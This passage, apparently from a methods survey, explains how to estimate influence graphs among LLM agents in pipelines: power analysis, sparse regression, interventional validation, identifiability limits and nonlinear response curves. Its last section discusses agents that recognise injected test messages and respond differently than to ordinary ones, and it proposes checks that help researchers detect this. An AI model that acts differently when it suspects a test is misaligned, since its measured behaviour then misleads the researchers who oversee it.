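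Scores from one run are not always independent, so counting them separately can overstate the sample size. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, let eight copies of Qwen3-122B talk in pairs for 30 rounds within preset groups. The copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire then changed more than those of copies that had not talked. Counting the eight as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, so eight agents could provide only about as much information as four independent ones. In some conditions, the estimated dependence was close to zero or negative. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating each run as one observation.

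Very small experiments cannot reach significance, however large the effect. With three runs per arm, an exact two-sided test can never give a p-value below 0.10, because there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. Passing the threshold of 0.0025 for 20 links takes at least six runs per arm.

Runs can also depend on each other. The 468 runs in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), 432 of them with groups of agents, used only three random seeds. Each seed fixed the agents' dispositions, starting stances and speaking order, so the paper does not treat its results as independent replications. New tasks and starting conditions are safer than repeats, and they need not take more calls. In the power analysis for *AgentFairBench* (2026), 50 matched sets with two calls each (100 calls per condition) and 36 sets with three calls each (108 calls per condition) both gave 97%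 power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

### What sparsity and a known graph save

Most agents in a pipeline probably respond to only a few others. The Lasso, a form of regression, uses this by penalizing the total absolute size of the gains, which sets many weak ones to exactly zero. Ordinary least squares almost never gives an exact zero, so its estimates include every possible link.

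*Sample Complexity of Sparse System Identification Problem* (Fattahi and Sojoudi, 2018) proves that a Lasso-type method can use many short runs to identify exactly which links exist. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the largest number of sources that any node has, but only logarithmically with the number of nodes and inputs. In this setting, least squares needs at least as many runs as there are nodes and inputs combined, because each run contributes only its last step. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so it does not give the actual number of runs needed.

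The proof also assumes a linear system, random injections and perfect measurements. Real links must exceed a minimum strength, and every direction must receive some excitation. The hardest condition for agents to meet is probably incoherence, which limits how closely a non-source node can resemble a combination of the real sources.

Suppose a coder follows a planner and a security adviser with gains of 0.5 each. A summariser that the coder never reads outputs 0.6 times the planner's score plus 0.6 times the adviser's. These weights sum to 1.2, which violates the condition that the sum be below 1. The gains of the two true links total 1.0, but a single false link from the summariser with a gain of 0.83 predicts the coder's score equally well. The Lasso penalises the false link less because its gain is smaller than that total, so it selects the summariser. If the summariser's weights were 0.4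 each, the false link would need a gain of 1.25, and the Lasso would select the true links.

Exploiting sparsity saves the most runs in large networks. In Fattahi and Sojoudi's simulations, a system with 200 states and inputs needed about 360 runs, and one with 2,000 needed about 400. However, the simulations allowed errors in 0.1% of all possible links, which is a loose standard for the larger system because it permits 2,000 errors in a network with roughly 12,000 to 17,000 real links. A chain of 30 masses joined by springs, with 90 states and inputs, took about 450 runs, five times the minimum for least squares. A pipeline of ten agents is smaller still, so the Lasso is more useful there for removing weak links than for saving runs.

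Longer runs made links harder to identify. For systems with 600 states and inputs, 330 runs of three steps met the 0.1% error standard, but 1,000 runs of seven steps still left errors in 0.42% of possible links. Fattahi and Sojoudi explain that the strongest patterns grow over time and make the others harder to detect.

Knowing the communication graph removes most of the unknowns. If each of ten agents reads two others and its own past, each agent's equation with two lags has six unknowns instead of 20, and the minimum number of runs falls from five to two. Yet the number of runs needed to detect a gain of 0.1 falls only from 202 to 198, because nearly all of those runs are needed to overcome noise. The graph helps more when it lets an analyst exclude an agent whose output closely tracks another's. If a summariser predicts 90% of the planner's variation, including the summariser in the coder's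 equation multiplies the runs needed to detect the planner's link to the coder by ten. An analyst who knows that the coder never reads the summaries can leave the summariser out.

A known graph also leaves fewer links to test. If five agents form a ring with five declared links, testing those links with a Bonferroni correction takes 211 runs per arm instead of 269. But these reductions assume the graph is complete. Wai and colleagues use least squares when most links are known and sparse recovery otherwise.

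### The methods compared

The run counts for injections and replays are based on the example with a gain of 0.1 and noise of 0.3, and the counts for prediction from logs are based on the regression with ten agents.

| Method | Inputs required | Access required | Runs | What it returns | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granger causality and transfer entropy | none, but agents must vary independently | complete logs | about 200 short runs for a linear fit; more for transfer entropy | directed links that improve prediction | common causes, copies and drift |
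| Wiener filter | none, but agents must vary independently | complete logs | long runs, because it uses earlier and later values | undirected candidate links | links agents that only share a receiver |
| Opinion-dynamics fit | varied starting opinions | opinions in every round, usually with a known graph | several short runs per question | gains and built-in opinions | attributes missing causes to the terms in the rule |
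| Input-output reconstruction | a separate injection at each agent | control of every agent's input or output | at least 538 to 1,614 for five agents | direct links and gains | Hayden and colleagues guarantee a correct candidate only if errors are small |
| Injection at one agent | one injection, with controls | control of one agent | 72 to 284 | total influence, or direct influence if measured at the next output | depends on dose and wording |
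| Blocking and replay | a replacement for a message | restorable contexts, files and tools | about 284 continuations per message | the effect of one message in one situation | redundant routes and incomplete checkpoints |
| Language model that reads the log | none | a finished log | one | a suspected agent and step | cannot separate causes from accompanying events |

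## Testing an influence graph on new runs and contexts

Most of these methods produce a graph even when their assumptions fail, so an experimenter has to check the graph against evidence that was not used to fit it.

### Known links, new runs and new interventions

One check is to apply the method to a pipeline whose links are already known. It is safer to build a link than to rely on a declared one, because an agent may ignore what it receives. For example, one agent can be replaced with a short program that follows another agent's score with a chosen gain. It is easier to guarantee that no link exists. If two groups of agents run on separate machines with no shared store or internet access, any link the method reports between them is false.

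The score on such a test needs a baseline. Suppose five agents have 5 real links out of 20 possible, and a method finds 4 of them plus 3 false ones. It classifies 80% of the possible links correctly, but a graph with no links would score 75%. Recall (the method found 80% of the real links) and precision (57% of the links it reported were real) are more informative.

A method that passes this test can still fail on another pipeline, so the graph of the real pipeline needs its own tests. The usual test is to fit the model on some runs and predict others. Pokharel and Dantu did this, and their anchor rule clearly held up with only one of three models. Holding out whole tasks is best, because a model can do well on a familiar task by learning where the agents usually end up. The forecast should also beat both a forecast of no change and one from a model in which the agents do not influence each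 other.

The strictest test is to predict the effect of an injection or a cut that the fit did not use. Recall the chain, in which the planner reaches the reviewer through the coder, and the star, in which it reaches the reviewer through an unlogged file. Injections at the planner produce the same responses in both. The two graphs disagree about other interventions:

| Total response of the reviewer | Chain | Star |
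|---|---|---|
| Unit injection at the planner | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Unit injection at the coder | 0.60 | 0 |
| Unit injection at the planner, with the coder's messages to the reviewer blocked | 0 | 0.48 |

This test can require only a few runs. The chain predicts that the reviewer's score will rise by 0.5 in the round after an injection at the coder, and the star predicts no change. If noise gives the score a standard deviation of 0.3, six or seven runs per arm are enough to distinguish the two. With replay, the experimenter can make the cut from a saved state. The experimenter should write down the prediction and its margin of error first, because a graph is easy to adjust afterwards to fit the result.

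### Perfect forecasts from the wrong links

A model can predict undisturbed runs perfectly and still be wrong about the links. *Multi-Agent System Identification with Nonlinear Sheaf Diffusion* (Anwer, Riess and Hale, 2026) shows when this happens in networks where each link compares two agents' states and turns the disagreement into a push on both. A sheaf is a mathematical structure that specifies what kind of state each agent has and which part of it each link compares. An observer who records only the agents' states can work out the total push on each agent, but not always the push from each link.

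Three agents form a ring, and every link gains an extra constant push of 0.6, upward at one end and downward at the other. Going around the ring, each agent gets an upward push from one neighbour and an equal downward push from the other, so its behaviour does not change. When Anwer and colleagues simulated this, the agents' paths with and without the extra pushes differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error, but the squared error in the pushes was 1.08, or 3 × 0.6².

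An unrestricted law of interaction is recoverable only if no such pattern of pushes cancels out at every agent, which means that the sheaf's first cohomology must be zero. If each agent has a single score and the links compare scores directly, the network must have no loops, ignoring the direction of the links. A chain therefore meets the condition, but a ring can meet it only if its links compare the agents' states differently. In one such ring, the same extra pushes changed the paths by up to 0.76.

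When cancelling patterns exist, the analyst can still recover the law by assuming it is a weighted sum of a few chosen functions. The data must then vary enough that any change in the weights has a visible effect. Formally, an information matrix calculated from the data must be positive definite, a condition similar to persistent excitation.

A forecasting test may not reveal that the data vary too little. The table shows two fits to noisy data from a three-agent ring.

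| Starting states in the data | Error in the fitted weights | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 12% | 0.003 |
| Confined to a narrow range | 841% | 0.000002 |

Fitting to the narrow data gave much worse weights but much better forecasts. The fit also described the pushes accurately on held-out paths but was badly wrong on a wider grid of states. Held-out runs should therefore include starting opinions and tasks outside the range used for fitting.

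These simulations used no language models, and the experimenters knew the links and each agent's own behaviour in advance. Links in a pipeline run one way, so their effects need not be equal and opposite, but constant effects can still cancel. If the planner's messages always raise the coder's score by 0.3 and the reviewer's always lower it by 0.3, the coder's scores show neither effect until someone blocks one of the two. Removing one link from the ring would also expose the extra pushes, because the agents it connected would be left with a push that nothing offsets.

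### How far the data determine the graph

Sometimes the data do not contain enough information for any method to recover the graph. Murphy, Lizotte and colleagues (2025), in *On the reconstruction limits of complex networks*, measure this with entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the graph. They define reconstructability as the share of this entropy that the data remove on average. Calculating it requires knowing the process that produced the data, so for real data they propose an estimate called the reconstruction index. If every graph is equally likely beforehand, the index is

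ψ = 1 − (entropy after seeing the data) / (entropy before)

The index is 0 if the data change nothing and 1 if they leave only one possible graph. For example, three agents have six possible links and therefore 2⁶ = 64 possible graphs, or 6 bits of entropy if all are equally likely. If the data leave only the chain and the star, with equal probability, 1 bit remains. The data have then removed 5 of the 6 bits, so the index is 5/6, or 0.83. Even with an index this high, we can't tell whether a filter on the coder's messages would protect the reviewer, because that depends on which of the two graphs is correct.

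An analyst can compute the index without knowing the true graph, but the result depends on the assumed model. Murphy and colleagues simulated networks of 100 nodes in which each node's behaviour depended on its neighbours' with a strength of 0.3. As they raised the assumed strength above 0.3, the index kept rising while the reconstructed graphs got worse. Assuming strong influence makes weak evidence look decisive, so the analyst can become confident in the wrong graph.

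Murphy and colleagues recommend fitting several models and choosing the one under which the observed data are most probable. Before trusting the index, the analyst generates artificial data from that model and checks that they resemble the real data. With recordings from 1,462 mouse neurons, this procedure gave an index of about 67%. However, the reconstructed network averaged 2.35 links per neuron, while anatomical data suggest about 79. They point to oversimplified models and unrecorded neurons, and suggest that better models might lower the index.

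Their examples use links without directions or strengths, but the same definition works for directed graphs. For a pipeline, the candidate models could be opinion rules with each possible link switched on or off. Five agents have about a million possible directed graphs, few enough to test every one. Ten agents have more than 10²⁷, so the search would require approximations.

### When the graph depends on the question

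All these tests assume a single influence graph. Bause and colleagues fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule separately to each question in a set of group discussions. Five agents answered multiple-choice questions over five rounds, each reading the others' responses. They used GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen2.5 models, all much less capable than the best models of 2026. The agents' stubbornness and the weights between them varied widely from question to question.

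The study measures an agent's influence by the weight of its starting opinion in the group's final opinion. One or a few agents usually had most of the influence, and they tended to be the more confident ones, meaning that their starting probabilities favoured particular answers more strongly. An agent's confidence relative to the others predicted its influence better than its confidence alone. In one set of discussions, a classifier used confidence and other features of the agents and their starting opinions to predict whether a given agent would become the most influential. It was right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for always answering no, because only one agent in five is the most influential.

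Some of the variation between questions is probably noise. Each fit estimates up to 25 free parameters from one short discussion, and the researchers excluded 4% of the fits because their influence estimates were so unstable. Bause and colleagues do not report how much the parameters change when a group discusses the same question again, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the questions.

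The averaging rule could also produce part of the link between confidence and influence. Suppose one agent starts with a probability of 0.95 on an answer, four start at 0.60, and all five end at 0.95. Because the rule only averages opinions, the fit must give the first agent all the influence. But the other four may have become more confident because everyone agreed. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could randomly alter one agent's expressed confidence and measure how far the others move.

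If the weights adapt usefully to each question, groups should be more accurate than a fixed weighting of the agents. Groups were more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt style on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, in 5 of 12 on BBQ, a test of social bias, and in only 1 of 12 on CommonsenseQA. The researchers had chosen the fixed weights to maximise accuracy, which made them harder to beat.

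If influence changes with the question, a graph fitted to all the questions together can show a structure that never occurs. For example, A might influence B with a gain of 0.8 on legal questions, while B influences A with the same gain on medical ones. With equal numbers of both and equally varied scores, the pooled fit has a gain of 0.4 in each direction. These gains form a feedback loop with a loop gain of 0.16, although neither kind of question produces a loop.

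A better model would describe how the weights change. Bause and colleagues suggest that an agent's influence could be proportional to exp(βC), where C is its confidence and β is how strongly the group favours confident agents. With β = 5, an agent with a confidence of 0.9 has 65% of the influence in a group with four others at 0.5. The analyst could estimate one β from many questions and test whether it predicts which agent has the most influence on new ones.

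### What agents receive and what moves them

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that limited attention creates a gap between what an agent is exposed to and what influences it. Each sender gets a score that combines the reader's exposure to it with its centrality in the network. A setting called attention width determines how far influence concentrates on the top scorers. If three senders have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their shares of influence equal those scores at a width of 1. At a width of 0.1, the first sender's share rises to 99%, and at a width of 10, the three shares are nearly equal.

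In one test, 24 agents running Qwen2.5-7B had to combine clues scattered among them, while a central agent insisted on a wrong answer. Groups answered correctly 9% of the time with narrow attention and 73% with wide attention.

However, attention width is a setting in the experiment's software, not a measurement of the language model. The software adds senders' messages to an agent's prompt, starting with the sender with the highest share, until the shares add up to 90%. With the narrow setting, most agents received only the central agent's messages and never saw the clues they needed. The experiment therefore shows that withholding messages can ruin a group's answer, but not that agents ignore messages they receive.

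Liu and colleagues came closer to testing the influence weights in a separate experiment, where agents estimated a number and gave some weight to their own starting estimates. Their model predicted the groups' final estimates fairly well, with an R² of 0.74 and a slope of 0.88 (ideally 1). But the model could predict a group's average accurately even if some individual links were wrong.

Measuring the gap directly would require leaving every message in the agent's context and injecting a change at each sender in turn. A gain near zero would mean that the agent received the message but did not act on it, or acted on it in a way the score does not capture. A possible example is the reviewer in *Precise but Uncoupled*, whose useful critiques often left the team's answer unchanged.

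### Gains away from where they were measured

Even for a single question, a gain may hold only near the conditions under which the experimenter measured it. If a smooth function f describes how a receiver responds to an input x, then near an operating point x₀

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀)

This is local linearisation. The gain is the slope at x₀, f′(x₀), and the slope can be very different elsewhere on the curve. Suppose the chance that a coder adopts a library follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−4(x−1))), where x is the strength of the planner's recommendation.

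| Strength of recommendation | Chance of adoption | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 |

An experimenter who tests only very weak recommendations would predict a 9% chance of adoption at a strength of 1, when the true chance is 50%.

The large differences between values in *ValueFlow* suggest that a new topic can move the operating point or change the curve. A longer context can weaken the effect of each message. A model update may change which rule fits. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 agents followed the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen rules closely, while Mistral Large agents fitted them worst. Drift during a run also matters, because it caused permutation tests to report false links.

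A paper that publishes a gain should also report the injection size, topics, model version and context length. If any of these changes, the experimenter can repeat a standard injection to check whether the gain has changed too. With unit injections and a noise standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a drop in gain from 0.8 to 0.4 takes about 18 runs per arm both before and after the change. Detecting a change of 0.1 takes about 282 runs per arm in each period.

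### Fitting curves instead of gains

An analyst can also fit the curve itself. Liu, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Joint Discovery of Graph Structure and Dynamics in Stochastic Interacting Particle Systems*, estimate an unknown graph and an unknown law of influence together. Apart from noise, their model for the change in agent i is

change in x_i = Σ_l b_l φ_l(x_i) + Σ_j a_ij Σ_k c_k ψ_k(x_j − x_i)

The first sum describes how the agent changes by itself, and the second describes how other agents influence it. The weights a_ij form the graph. The analyst chooses the basis functions φ and ψ beforehand. These are simple functions, such as the gap between two opinions or the cube of that gap.

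These two shapes can describe an agent that gives less weight to opinions further from its own. If the response is 0.5 × gap − 0.5 × gap³, the agent moves by 0.096 when the gap is 0.2 and by 0.144 when it is 0.8. A linear model fitted to small gaps would predict a move of about 0.4 for the gap of 0.8.

The extra flexibility requires more data, covering the full range of gaps. For ten agents, three shapes add only three coefficients to the 90 link weights if every link shares the same curve. If each link has its own curve, there are 270 coefficients. A shared curve is doubtful when agents have different roles, because a reviewer may respond to a planner differently than a coder does.

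Doubling every a_ij and halving every c_k also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scale of the weights is ambiguous. Liu, Gao and Duan fix the scale by requiring the squares of each agent's incoming weights to sum to 1. With this constraint, the model cannot represent an agent that ignores everyone, and the weights don't show how agents differ in overall responsiveness. The weights also cannot be negative, so under a shared curve, one agent cannot move away from an opinion that draws another closer.

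The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the graph with the curves fixed and estimating the curves with the graph fixed. Each step is a least-squares problem, but the procedure can stop at a suboptimal solution, so running it from several starting points is worthwhile. The solution is unique only if the data vary enough to separate the effects of different agents, which the paper states as a coercivity condition. The method accurately recovered both the graph and the curves in simulations. For a pipeline with few runs, a sensible compromise is to measure the response at three or four doses on the most important links and keep a linear model for the rest.

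### Agents that recognise the injection

An agent that recognises an injection as a test may not respond as it would to an ordinary message. Suppose the true gain is 0.5, but the agent spots the injection in 40% of runs and ignores it. The measured gain is then 0.3, and more runs will reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias. If larger injections are easier to spot, the measured gain will also fall as injection size increases, which looks the same as an ordinary curved response.

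Some injections are much more conspicuous than others. The codewords that Xie and colleagues planted are unlike anything a planner would normally write, whereas a changed library recommendation could pass for an ordinary message. An experimenter can ask a separate language model to pick out the injected messages from a mixture of injected and ordinary ones. If it does no better than chance, the agents are less likely to have noticed the injections, although an agent also sees the surrounding context. The agents may mention a suspected test in their written reasoning, but the absence of any mention is only weak evidence that they didn't suspect one.

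A stronger check uses only messages the planner could have sent. The experimenter restores the pipeline to one saved state, lets the planner write its message 50 times, and passes each version to the coder. The messages then differ only because of the planner's random choice of words. If the coder follows these natural differences with a gain of 0.5 but injected ones with a gain of 0.3, the injections do not measure ordinary influence. Like Shah's null intervention, this check works only if the planner's messages differ enough.
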